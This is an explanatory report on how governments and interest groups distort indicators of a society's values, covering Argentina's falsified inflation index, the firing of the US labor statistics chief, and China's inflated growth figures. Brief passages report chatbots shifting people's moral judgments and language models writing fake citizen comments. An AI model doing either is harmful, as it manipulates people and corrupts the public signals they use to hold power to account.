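# How governments, interest groups and AI systems distort the indicators of a society's values

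## What these indicators measure and how the powerful can distort them

A social indicator is a published measure that people use to judge something they cannot observe directly. Nobody can see how much a population trusts its courts, or how free people in a distant province feel to complain about their governor. So voters, journalists, researchers and officials look at things they can measure, such as survey answers, prices, registered associations and votes. Many of these measures bear on a society's values, meaning what its members think is right, what they will tolerate, and whether they can contradict the people in charge without suffering for it.

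Those with the most to lose from an unfavorable indicator can often influence it. A government employs the statisticians, licenses the associations and can intimidate survey respondents. Companies and interest groups can pay for letters in the names of citizens who never wrote them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made it cheap to write such letters and to invent citizens to sign them.

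| Indicator | What it counts | What people take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | Prices, output, pollution, crime | How well the government is doing, and whether it will admit to bad news |
| Opinion polls | Answers from a sample of the population | What the public believes and whom it supports |
| Parties and civic groups | Organisations that exist and operate | Whether people may organise against those in power |
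| Expert indices | Scores that specialists give to countries | How free or democratic a country is compared with others |
| Public comments | Submissions to an agency about a draft rule | Who cares about the rule, and on which side |
| Online debate | Posts, replies, shares and likes | What people say when no interviewer is asking |
| Elections | Secret votes | What people want when nobody can see their choice, and whether rulers can lose |

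A price index can indicate a society's values because a government that publishes its own bad news accepts a check on its power, and because voters use such figures to judge whether officials tell the truth. Expert indices can be distorted without anyone approaching the experts. The experts score a country partly from its statistics, polls and visible opposition, so a falsehood in any of these can pass into the score.

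### Why a society needs outside signs

A person who wonders whether her values have gone wrong can check them only against those same values. If they have all shifted together, she will find nothing wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, illustrates this with a thought experiment: if engineers had trained AI systems in the 1960s, those systems would have had worse moral defects than today's, and many people at the time would have seen no problem.

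*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses a mathematical model to show how this blindness could sustain itself. The model simulates a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. People use their assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate, regardless of how well those values or that picture suit the surrounding conditions. Person and assistant can therefore both drift away from what suits those conditions without losing trust in each other, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. The trap follows from how they chose to write the equation for use, so it illustrates a possibility and is not evidence about real users. They can detect it only because they gave the simulated world a reference point, a set of values that best fits current conditions.

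Real societies have no such reference point. They have feedback, most of it indirect, and much of it comes from indicators. The measures in the table can show whether a society has three things it needs to discover that it has gone wrong: people who still dare to disagree, real rivals to the government, and official claims that match what people see around them. None of the measures can settle whether the society's values are good.

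It also needs to find out before value lock-in, a state in which one set of values is so entrenched that later correction is very unlikely. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that lock-in could happen within the lifetimes of people now living. He takes his definition from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under that definition, global value lock-in happens at a given moment if many different values might have won out among powerful actors before it, but afterwards all of those actors hold values from a much smaller set and will almost certainly never adopt any others.

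Nothing of this kind has ever lasted, because rulers die, their successors think differently, rivals invade and inventions upset plans. MacAskill attributes this to the limits of the technology available so far. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, might enforce a constitution without ageing, and its owners could keep copies of the original system to check that later versions had not departed from it. He thinks this is likely enough to matter, though he does not claim to know that it will happen.

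MacAskill argues that leaders who can count on ten years in power can spend them securing the next twenty, and those twenty securing forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and he thinks the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent control exists. This step matters here even to readers who doubt the rest of his argument. If he is right, correction is still easy in the early years, but somebody has to notice that it is needed. Citizens who read invented approval ratings and see an opposition that the government runs are much less likely to notice.

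### Five routes of distortion

A person holds an opinion and states it, somebody else records it, and an office or a company publishes the total for all responses. Anyone with a stake in the result can intervene at any of these stages.

1. Falsify the number. From 2007 Argentina's government published inflation figures far below those of private economists.
2. Pressure or replace the measurer. In 2016 Russia's justice ministry put the country's best-known independent pollster on its register of "foreign agents".
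3. Frighten the respondent. Many Iranians hid their dislike of the Shah until the protests of 1978 grew, according to Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*.
4. Invent the people counted. In 2017 a US regulator received millions of comments on its internet rules under made-up names or the names of people who had not written them.
5. Change the opinions themselves. In an experiment that *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes, short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments, and the shift was still there after 14 days.

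Successful pressure on the people who produce an indicator is called capture. The actor gains control over them, so the indicator serves the actor it should check. Inventing people is a form of astroturfing, which is organised activity disguised as the spontaneous action of ordinary people. Nearly everything in the list can also be called gaming, which means acting so that an indicator improves while the thing it stands for does not.

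Some of these distortions are much easier to detect than others. When officials falsify a number, some employees usually know the real one, and newspapers can report the dismissal of a chief statistician. Comments from invented people may repeat the same phrases, or appear under the names of living people who then object. Distortion is hardest to detect when respondents hide their views out of fear, because the pollster does honest work, the respondents answer calmly, and the published percentage matches the questionnaires exactly.

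Changing people's opinions is on this list because an actor under scrutiny may control what people read and hear, conceal that it does so, and then cite the resulting opinions as independent approval. Its inclusion is debatable, since every election campaign tries to change opinions, and winning people over by argument is not usually considered distortion. MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives an extreme example. He expects that the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse its leader, because the regime would have designed its subjects to do so. A careful poll there would correctly find overwhelming support.

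### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two observations from the 1970s explain why important indicators get distorted. The first came from monetary policy. Central banks had noticed that growth in certain measures of money moved in step with inflation and other things they cared about, so they began to set policy by those measures. The relationships then broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, commented on this at a conference in Sydney, which the Reserve Bank of Australia dates to July 1975 and whose papers were published the next year. Goodhart said that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it as a means of control.

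Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" in a recollection that the blog post *Goodhart's Law* (2018) reproduces, though he saw a real pattern behind it. Oil shocks and a property crash had disturbed many economic relationships in those years, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures that authorities had picked as targets. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds a point that popular versions tend to omit. The regularity may have been genuine under the institutions that operated while the data were collected, but the decision to steer by it changed those institutions, so the law can apply even when nobody lies.

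The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who long studied how to evaluate government programmes, was thinking of something closer to cheating. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, failed to record some complaints, which made the rate inaccurate. Some also did worse damage, to justice itself, by rewarding burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to extra unsolved burglaries, possibly including ones they had not committed.

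Campbell compared Chicago's vote count with its census. People in the region trusted the census and distrusted the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

Campbell qualified his law, which would otherwise imply that a society should trust least the indicators it relies on most. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal and offered the law for the United States at least, with Soviet factory targets as a hint that it might hold more widely. He also named an exception, the American cost-of-living index, which already guided important decisions but seemed to him relatively immune to distortion. Heavy use, then, creates pressure to distort an indicator, but the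 effect of that pressure depends on how a country organises the people who do the measuring. Campbell wanted researchers to study the arrangements that had resisted distortion.

### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran gave the standard account of how fear changes the opinions people state. He separates a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from her public preference, which she conveys to others. Preference falsification is stating a view in public that one doesn't hold in private, because of perceived pressure. The word "perceived", from a later definition by Kuran quoted in The Hindu, matters because a respondent who wrongly believes that the interviewer reports to the police will change her answer just as much as one who is right.

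According to Kuran, a person choosing what political position to take in public weighs how others will reward or punish her against the discomfort of misrepresenting what she thinks. Her voice alone will not change the regime, so she has little to gain from honesty beyond her own integrity. Enough people in this position can make a government they privately hate appear to have broad support. That apparent support may collapse after a minor shock, and Kuran has a formal model of how this happens.

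Kuran documents that before the Iranian revolution, outward signs completely misled people who had excellent information and every reason to get it right. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. The Soviet Union backed him until his last few weeks in power. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as that December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country to take him in when his French visa expired.

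This is strong evidence that the signs failed, but weaker evidence about why. Intelligence agencies misjudge things for many reasons, some Iranians surely changed their minds during 1978, and nobody had held a secret ballot in 1977 that would show how much hatred the public calm concealed. Kuran himself warns that after a revolution almost any writer can explain it as inevitable. His theory is more careful than most, but he still has to infer what Iranians privately thought under the Shah.

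This pressure can exist without a dictator. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which covers ways to ask people about their values so that AI systems can follow them, criticises free-text answers because they are often slogans such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police". A slogan may stand for a worked-out position on child welfare or public spending, or it may just show which side the writer is on. When the pressure comes from friends and neighbours, with no powerful actor behind it, preference falsification still makes a poll misleading, but it would be wrong to accuse anyone of rigging the poll.

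### How to tell distortion from ordinary error

Every indicator is wrong to some degree, and much of the error is innocent. A well-run poll of a thousand people can miss by about three percentage points through chance alone. Other errors recur in the same direction every time. American censuses in Campbell's day missed young black men in particular, and that could happen without any official wanting it to. It helps to think of any published figure as a sum:

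published figure = true value + chance error + bias of the method + distortion

An indicator can be wrong because of chance, a flawed method or distortion, which is error introduced by someone with a stake in how the indicator is read. Larger samples reduce only chance error, and an outsider cannot separate the other two from the published figure alone. A flawed method may make the government look good by accident, so an error that suits someone is a reason for suspicion but falls well short of proof.

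Proving distortion requires an independent benchmark, a measure of the same thing gathered by someone the monitored actor does not control. Suppose a university has tracked prices for ten years, and its inflation rate has always been about half a point above the official one. That steady gap probably reflects method; perhaps the university samples more expensive cities. If the gap jumps to ten points in the month after a minister replaces the head of the statistics office, differences in method no longer explain much of it. The size of the gap matters less than when it changes and whether the change serves someone's interest. A benchmark that began before the dispute is therefore far more useful than one that critics set up afterwards.

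Without an independent check, even the simplest cheating can go unnoticed for years. In Campbell's example, police could leave complaints unrecorded because no second record of them existed. In a school experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to test questions.

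Benchmarks can also be unreliable. The university's price index can be biased, its staff can have political leanings, and a government that dislikes the comparison can target them too. A second pollster won't expose answers distorted by fear if respondents are equally afraid of both pollsters. In that case, the benchmark has to come from a method that protects respondents, such as a secret ballot with an honest count or a list experiment, in which people report how many statements they agree with but not which ones.

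Even a perfect benchmark can't reveal that someone has deliberately changed people's opinions, because a second honest survey would produce the same result as the first. Researchers instead need to compare people who were exposed to the influence with similar people who were not, while there are still unexposed people to study.

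## Argentina's inflation index from 2007 to 2015, and later disputes over official figures

Argentina's government falsified its consumer price index for almost nine years, and the case is unusually well documented because other people kept measuring the same prices. The index came from the national statistics institute (INDEC), which tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services and weights each category by how much households spend on it. Inflation is the rate at which that cost rises.

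### The takeover of INDEC

Inflation reached 12.3% in 2005. The government responded with price controls and boycotts of retailers, and during 2006 it also began to press INDEC's professional staff, as Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia recount in *Learning from Potentially-Biased Statistics* (2016). Officials asked for the identities of the shops where INDEC collected prices, which would have let them pressure those shops. They asked for automatic substitutions that would give less weight to the goods whose prices were rising fastest. They also wanted INDEC to record the controlled price of a good even when the shop did not have the good in stock.

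In early 2007 the government took control of INDEC, the national statistics agency. Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the price index, had lost her job by February, and an assistant to Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of interior commerce, replaced her. INDEC's director resigned in March, and the head of the national household survey lost her post in July. The official monthly inflation rate dropped to 0.4% in February, and the annual rate soon fell below 10%. INDEC announced "methodological changes" but never disclosed what they were, and it stopped publishing some of the detailed series that outsiders could have used to check the total. In September it altered the figure for Mendoza province before publishing it.

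INDEC staff demonstrated every month and went on strike, and former employees told the public what had happened. In 2008 workers had their wages cut, and government supporters physically assaulted some of them.

Private economists had started to publish their own estimates. The government objected that their samples were small and unrepresentative, which was a fair complaint about some. In 2011 Moreno demanded that they disclose their methods, and when most refused, he fined some of them 500,000 pesos. A judge rejected the fines that May. In September the government wrote to the consultants again and threatened criminal prosecution if they continued to publish. Opposition members of Congress, whom the law protected from prosecution, got around the threat by publishing a monthly average of the private estimates themselves.

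Provincial governments were easier to silence because they depended on federal money. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) reports that seven provinces had announced they would stop publishing their own inflation figures.

### An index built from supermarket websites

The economist Alberto Cavallo measured prices in a way that Argentina's government could not easily obstruct. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the price of every product on the websites of large supermarkets in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The average supermarket listed about 20,000 products. Cavallo used these records to build a price index.

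1. For each product, divide today's price by yesterday's. A carton of milk that goes from 10 pesos to 10.20 has a ratio of 1.02.
2. Within each category, take the geometric mean of the ratios: multiply all n of them together and take the nth root. If there are only two kinds of milk and the other one did not change, the result is √(1.02 × 1.00), or about 1.01, a rise of 1%.
3. Multiply the daily results together to get the category's price level since the start.
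4. Average the categories, using the weights from the official index.

In symbols, where p is the price of product i on day t, n is the number of products in category j that day, w is the category's official weight and W is the sum of the weights used:

R(j,t) = [ ∏ᵢ p(i,t) / p(i,t−1) ]^(1/n)

I(j,t) = R(j,1) × R(j,2) × … × R(j,t)

S(t) = Σⱼ (wⱼ / W) × I(j,t)

Cavallo compared his index with the official figures for food, drink and household products only, because supermarket prices don't cover rent, schooling or medical care. The goods supermarkets sell make up just under half of the Argentine index by weight. Since both sides of the comparison cover the same categories, the gap he found can't be explained by items missing from the websites.

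He also needed to show that the method works in countries where nobody suspects the statisticians of manipulating the figures. In Chile, the online index gave average annual inflation of 3.00%, against an official 3.19%. In Venezuela, the figures were 27.43% and 29.38%. The online and official indexes also matched well in Brazil and Colombia, although in Brazil, where the supermarket had a small market share, they often moved at different times.

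Annual inflation in Argentina was 20.14% by the online index and 8.38% by the official one. The table shows how the price of a 100-peso basket would change over four years at each rate.

| After | At the official rate | At the online rate | Online level above official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 108 | 120 | 11% |
| 2 years | 117 | 144 | 23% |
| 3 years | 127 | 173 | 36% |
| 4 years | 138 | 208 | 51% |

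A pension that rose in line with the official figure would, after four years, buy about a third less at the supermarket, though official statistics would show no loss. This estimate is rough because it compounds an average rate, and the real gap opened somewhat faster. Between October 2007 and March 2011, the online index rose by more than 100% and the official one by 35%.

Cavallo checked whether his choice of retailer or products explained the gap between his inflation estimate and INDEC's. He used prices from a second supermarket, a small online shop for richer customers. He built an index from only the 597 products that had been under price controls, in case INDEC was relying on those. He also copied the official basket for measuring extreme poverty, which INDEC had described in enough detail for him to match it item by item. The basket's cost rose by 91% using his prices and by 31% using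 INDEC's. His version also jumped in March 2008, when striking farmers blocked the roads and food ran short, while the official version hardly changed.

The official series gave the wrong level of inflation, but it rose and fell at the same times as the online series. Measured month by month, the two moved together more closely in Argentina than in any of the other four countries. Cavallo found that he could reproduce the official series well by dividing the online inflation rate by three. He inferred that somebody was probably shrinking the total at the end of the process, where only a handful of people see it, instead of altering thousands of individual prices. This explanation is plausible, but Cavallo calls the question open, and the evidence for how the figure was produced is much weaker than the evidence that it was false.

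His index began after the takeover, so it cannot show when the gap opened, but the province of San Luis had an older price index that can. Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016), in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*, note that the San Luis index tracked INDEC's closely before 2007 and then showed much higher inflation. San Luis kept the old method for longer than other provinces did. Bevacqua later led a private index that followed INDEC's former procedure, and its results agreed with the online ones. Measures with different sources, cities and authors all put inflation about ten percentage points above the official rate, which makes an innocent explanation very hard to defend.

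The false price data also distorted other statistics. INDEC reported that 9.9% of the population was poor in early 2011, but with Cavallo's prices the figure is 25.9%. Statisticians also subtract inflation from the rise in spending to calculate output growth, and Cavallo estimates that using his inflation rate lowers growth in the year to March 2011 to 0.5%. He presents this as an approximation because supermarket prices don't closely reflect the prices of everything an economy produces. Other researchers have used satellites to check growth figures.

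INDEC's own figures were also inconsistent. By late 2012 its consumer price index showed inflation of about 10%, but the price measure it used to calculate growth showed about 20%. If INDEC had used 10% for both, its figures would have shown the economy growing by an implausible 15% a year or more.

Understating inflation reduced the government's payments on bonds linked to the official rate, and a false budget forecast let it avoid sharing some tax revenue with the provinces. Cavallo thinks these gains were trivial compared with the damage. He guesses that the government persisted because officials wanted to hide a rise in inflation they thought was temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit that they had lied.

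### How the public discounted the official figure

Most Argentines knew the official inflation figures were false. In a monthly survey, households' inflation expectations followed private estimates and diverged from the official rate soon after the government took over INDEC. The survey didn't show whether people had stopped using INDEC's figures or were still using them but correcting for the manipulation. Cavallo and colleagues designed an experiment to find out.

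In December 2012 they added some questions to an established online opinion poll, with 3,138 people in the final sample. A control group of 750 received no information. The others fell at random into six groups of about 400, and each group read that inflation over the past year had been 10%, 20% or 30%, either according to INDEC or according to private estimates. None of this was invented. INDEC really had a figure near each level (the third was wage growth, which Argentine economists used as a rough guide to inflation), and so did private sources, thanks partly to a think tank close to the government whose estimate was 10%. Everyone then stated what they thought inflation had actually been. These were the average answers:

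| Figure that respondents read | Attributed to INDEC | Attributed to private estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |
| None (control group) | 28.3% | 28.3% |

The average answer rose from 28.5% to 42.1% as the INDEC figure people read increased, so they were not ignoring INDEC. But they did not take its figures at face value. They gave a higher answer after reading 20% from INDEC than after reading 20% from a private source, apparently because they assumed that the truth was worse than the official figure. The simplest rule that fits these answers is that people added ten points to any official figure, which was roughly the actual gap at the time. Under that rule, an official 20% should have the same effect as a private 30%. The average answers were close, at 33.6% and 34.8%, and the difference could easily be chance.

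Cavallo and colleagues also cite the match between an official 10% and a private 20%. The averages for these two figures are even closer, but they are weaker evidence because neither differs much from the control group's average. Argentines had been reading both figures in the news for years, so hearing them again gave them little reason to change their answers.

The unrepresentative sample is a bigger worry. Six in ten respondents had a college degree, compared with 16% of Argentine adults, and a far smaller share had voted for the president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, than in the country as a whole. Government supporters might have corrected the official figures less. Reweighting the answers to match the population gave similar results, which is some reassurance, but it cannot show how the kinds of people who never join online polls would have answered.

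A false indicator can still carry information if people know roughly how false it is. Argentines could estimate the error because the bias was fairly steady and private estimates reached them despite the government's fines and threats. If the government had managed to suppress those estimates, households would have had only their own shopping to go by. An erratic bias would also have been harder to correct for. Formal models of discounting make this point precise.

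The false figures may also have made it harder for the government to lower inflation expectations. Compared with respondents who read a private estimate of 20%, those who read 30% raised their answers much more than those who read 10% lowered theirs. In early 2013, price controls temporarily slowed inflation, from 25.8% in January to 17.7% in May on the online measure, but household expectations stayed near 30%. Cavallo and colleagues suspect that people had learned from years of false statistics to believe bad news and doubt good news. That is reasonable, but people may simply have expected the controls to end, and the experiment had no comparison group of people who had never lived with false figures.

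### Censure and repair

Outside pressure on Argentina to fix its index worked slowly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and relies on their statistics, agreed in 2010 to help the country build a new one. That effort achieved little, and in February 2013 the IMF formally censured Argentina for the poor quality of its data. By then The Economist had already replaced the official inflation rate with one calculated from online prices.

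A new official index appeared in January 2014. It matched the private estimates at first but diverged from them within months. That April the government announced it would stop publishing the official poverty figures.

INDEC's statistics began to be repaired only after the opposition won the presidency. In December 2015 the institute's new head, Jorge Todesca, described it as "scorched earth" and suspended its price indices, which left Argentina without an official national inflation rate for a time. Bevacqua returned as technical director and said a replacement would take eight months. Cavallo and Bertolotto built a substitute series from INDEC's figures up to the end of 2006, San Luis's for most of 2007 and online prices after that, but nobody could recover what INDEC itself would have measured in the years after 2006.

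The repair seems to have lasted. Ten years later, official inflation figures generally agreed with independent forecasts, according to Miller's *In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling*, a Reuters report from February 2026. A new dispute over inflation data prompted the report.

### The index update that Argentina shelved in 2026

INDEC's basket still reflected what households bought in 2004. It gave significant weight to DVDs, newspapers and landline telephones, and too little to electricity and health care, whose prices had soared as President Javier Milei cut subsidies (Debre, 2026, *Argentina’s 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say*). INDEC had prepared new weights from a 2017–18 household survey and planned to start using them on 10 February 2026. On 2 February its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned after more than six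 years in the post.

The economy minister, Luis Caputo, openly linked Marco Lavagna's resignation to a disagreement over when to overhaul the inflation index. He and Milei wanted to wait until the fall in inflation was secure, and he argued that the change "makes virtually no difference", according to MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026). The president's spokesmen denied any political motive and said they did not want to disturb comparisons over time. Lavagna gave no explanation at first. Raúl Llaneza, a union delegate at INDEC, called the timing alarming and demanded an institute independent of political power, as La Nación reported in *Por qué renunció Marco Lavagna al Indec*.

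A new basket can make inflation figures harder to compare over time, since inflation may appear to change when only the weights have. But statistics offices update their baskets routinely and can publish both versions for a while. Five market sources told Miller that the new index would probably have shown at least slightly higher inflation, and Milei owed much of his popularity to bringing inflation down.

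None of this amounts to falsification. The January figure, published on the old basket, was 2.9%, higher than most independent economists had calculated, and Debre found analysts relieved by the bad news. That comparison is stronger evidence against falsification than a high figure alone, because the false index of 2007–2015 also rose in bad months.

Keeping the old basket had a modest effect on measured inflation. Equilibra, a private consultancy, recalculated the index with the newer weights and got 28.1% inflation for January to October 2026, against the official 26.3%, as Perfil reported in *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2%, pero con la nueva medición*. That puts the price level about 1.4% higher, whereas the gap in March 2011 was nearly 50%. Santiago Casas, an economist interviewed by Perfil, cautioned that the newer weights give a lower figure in some months, so the old basket does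 not systematically understate inflation. Because Equilibra changed only the weights, its recalculation does not test whether INDEC collects prices honestly.

The city of Buenos Aires publishes its own price index. In July 2026 the national inflation rate of 2.1% was well below the city's, according to Jueguen (2026), in *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%*. The capital's residents pay different prices from the rest of the country, so a gap in one month doesn't show that the national figure is wrong. A gap that lasted and grew would give more reason to question it.

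The government has since changed its reason for waiting. In September its spokesman, Adrián Ravier, admitted that the index needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was approaching, as Ámbito reported in *INDEC*. By then Milei was also disputing INDEC's figures on economic activity, and Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026) linked this to renewed fears for the institute's independence. On 24 November, with the update still on hold, the cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, defended the existing index as "robust" and in line with international standards, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026).

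A politician who decides when statisticians may improve their method has some control over the result, even if every price in the index is accurate. An election is a political reason for delay, and a government that gives that reason should expect people to doubt the figures.

### The dismissal at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes American employment and inflation figures, including the cost-of-living index that Campbell thought relatively immune to distortion. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July, and that its estimates for May and June had been too high by 258,000. Hours later President Donald Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He claimed that she had faked the numbers to make him look bad, and *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, from the Economic Policy Institute,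 quotes him calling them "rigged".

Trump offered no evidence that the figures were falsified. The revisions were unusually large, but the BLS always revises its first estimates as more employers answer the survey, as CBS News explains in *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. Here the accusation came from the politician whom the figures embarrassed, and it put pressure on the people who produce them.

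The events that followed look little like those in Argentina in 2007. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a critic of the BLS from a conservative think tank, to lead the bureau, but the White House withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A career deputy ran the bureau in the meantime. The eventual nominee, Brett Matsumoto, had worked there since 2015. William Beach, a former commissioner from Trump's first term, said he was "relieved", as Gurley and Ackerman report in *Trump taps career staffer to lead statistics agency whose chief he fired*.

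The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Mutikani's *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (2026) found no evidence of manipulated data. The bureau had continued to report job losses in some months, and on the day of the vote it published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. Matsumoto had promised senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance, along with the supporting research, which is the opposite of what INDEC's new managers did in 2007.

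The BLS has continued to publish bad news under him. For November 2026 it reported a loss of 6,000 jobs, when economists had forecast a gain of about 86,000, and it cut its estimates for the two previous months by 78,000, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. An agency trying to please the president would be unlikely to cut its first estimates by so much, though it could in principle publish bad figures and conceal worse ones, as INDEC did for years.

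The bureau also has more ordinary problems that could harm its figures without anyone falsifying them. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after layoffs and resignations. It has reduced the sample for its consumer price index, and a government shutdown left it with no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. Some problems predate the dismissal. The Labor Department's inspector general faulted the bureau for releasing data at improper times in 2024, according to Revell (2026), in *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*. INDEC has also lost experienced specialists to better-paid private jobs. A weakened statistical office makes more honest mistakes, which politicians can use as an excuse to call the figures rigged.

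Erica Groshen, who ran the BLS from 2013 to 2017, welcomed Matsumoto's appointment but worries about the staff below him. The administration plans to strip job protection from an estimated 50,000 federal employees whose work it considers relevant to policy. Groshen objects that statisticians don't make policy, even though their numbers affect it, and she fears that the administration will ignore the distinction. Matsumoto's promise about changes of method depends on career staff being able to refuse him, which would be riskier if he or a successor could fire them for it.

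## China's growth and air-pollution figures

In China, officials below the national level did much of the documented falsification of growth and pollution figures, and they wanted to mislead their superiors. This differs from the case of Argentina, where the national government falsified an index that its citizens read.

Beijing sets local governments targets for growth, investment and cleaner air, and officials who meet them improve their chances of promotion. These rewards can improve officials' performance, but they can also lead officials to cheat, and for a long time the same officials supplied the figures used to judge them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the central government (the principal) depends on local officials (its agents) who know more than it does and have different goals. Guojun He, an economist who studies Chinese pollution data, discusses this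 problem in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020).

### How Beijing's corrections fell behind

China's leaders knew about the problem. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party secretary of Liaoning province and later premier, told the US ambassador that he preferred to judge Liaoning's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending, according to a New York Fed post on Chinese growth. In 2017 Liaoning's governor admitted that local officials had inflated fiscal revenue between 2011 and 2014. In 2018 Inner Mongolia's government conceded that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist.

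Outsiders could see a symptom of this in the published totals. The provinces' output should add up to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. But the local figures exceeded the national one by 5 to 6 percentage points between 2003 and 2016, according to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*. The gap existed because the National Bureau of Statistics did not believe the provinces' figures and marked them down. When GDP is broken down by sector, industry accounts for the whole gap.

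The bureau then had to guess how large the exaggeration was. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Chen, Chen and colleagues checked its guesses by re-estimating the output of industrial, construction and trading firms from value-added tax records. They found the bureau's corrections roughly accurate until 2008. After that, local governments exaggerated more, but the bureau's corrections stayed about the same size. In the working paper, they estimated that true growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate; in the published version, they put the gap at 1.7 points for 2008 to 2016. Over six years, a gap of that size makes the reported economy about a tenth too large.

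The error that China's statisticians had to correct for grew over time, unlike the fairly steady one Argentine households faced. This growth may have misled the central government even though it already distrusted the figures. It's also possible that Beijing, which has a national growth target of its own, didn't look very hard for reasons to lower the total. The tax records can show that the correction was too small, but not why.

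Starting with the 2019 figures, the national statistics bureau has calculated provincial GDP itself, but it still relies on information from firms and offices that local officials can pressure. The change also makes the provincial totals consistent with the national one, so outsiders can no longer see the mismatch that first pointed to the problem.

### Night-time light as a check on growth

Satellites photograph the light that towns, roads and factories give off at night. Growing economies usually become brighter, and a governor who wants to exaggerate growth can't easily change what a satellite records. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this to compare democracies with autocracies. In simplified form, the test rests on two relationships:

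growth in light = b × true growth

reported growth = (1 + s) × true growth

Here b is how strongly light responds to the economy, and s is the share by which a government overstates growth. Putting the two together gives:

reported growth = [(1 + s) / b] × growth in light

The term in brackets is the elasticity of GDP with respect to light, meaning the percentage rise in reported GDP that accompanies a 1% rise in light. Nobody can observe s directly, but if b is the same everywhere, a country that exaggerates will report more growth for the same increase in light.

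Martinez applied the test to 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, measuring democracy with political freedom scores from Freedom House, an American organisation. The same increase in light came with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. In an example from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After ten years at those rates, an economy that had grown by 22% would appear to have grown by 31%.

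However, b may differ between countries for reasons unrelated to lying. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, measured the relationship between light and GDP within three countries, using data from the same family of satellites as Martinez. A 1% rise in a Chinese province's light went with a 0.41% rise in its official GDP. The figure was about 0.10% for American states and close to zero for Indonesian provinces. In the United States, light has been declining while the economy grows by about 2% a year, perhaps because of LED lamps and concern about light pollution. Gibson and colleagues also point out that these satellites pass long after people have gone home for the evening, and that the link with output comes mostly from newly lit areas. The data therefore clearly show a new suburb but may miss growth such as busier restaurants in an existing town.

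Gibson and colleagues were criticising a different practice, in which researchers take an elasticity from one setting and apply it in another, but their results matter for Martinez too. Many rich countries are democracies. If light has stopped following growth there, democracies will report less growth for each extra unit of light even when nobody cheats anywhere. (China's high figure is ambiguous for another reason, since exaggerated GDP would itself raise it.)

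Martinez replies that the difference between regimes remains when he accounts for level of development, economic structure and many other characteristics. He adds that it is larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face fewer constraints, which street lamps don't explain. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, a World Bank working paper, gives him some further support. It finds that the relationship between light and economic activity varies little across groups of emerging and developing economies, though this finding doesn't cover rich democracies. On balance, the evidence that autocracies exaggerate more is good, but the exact figure of 35% is less certain.

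Democracies can overstate their growth too. Chan and co-authors used night-time light to look for overstated growth in democracies and found that overstatement tended to precede gains for the incumbent, with a 1% overstatement associated with a 0.5% increase in voting intentions. If democracies do exaggerate, Martinez measured only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies, and autocracies' total exaggeration is larger than his estimate.

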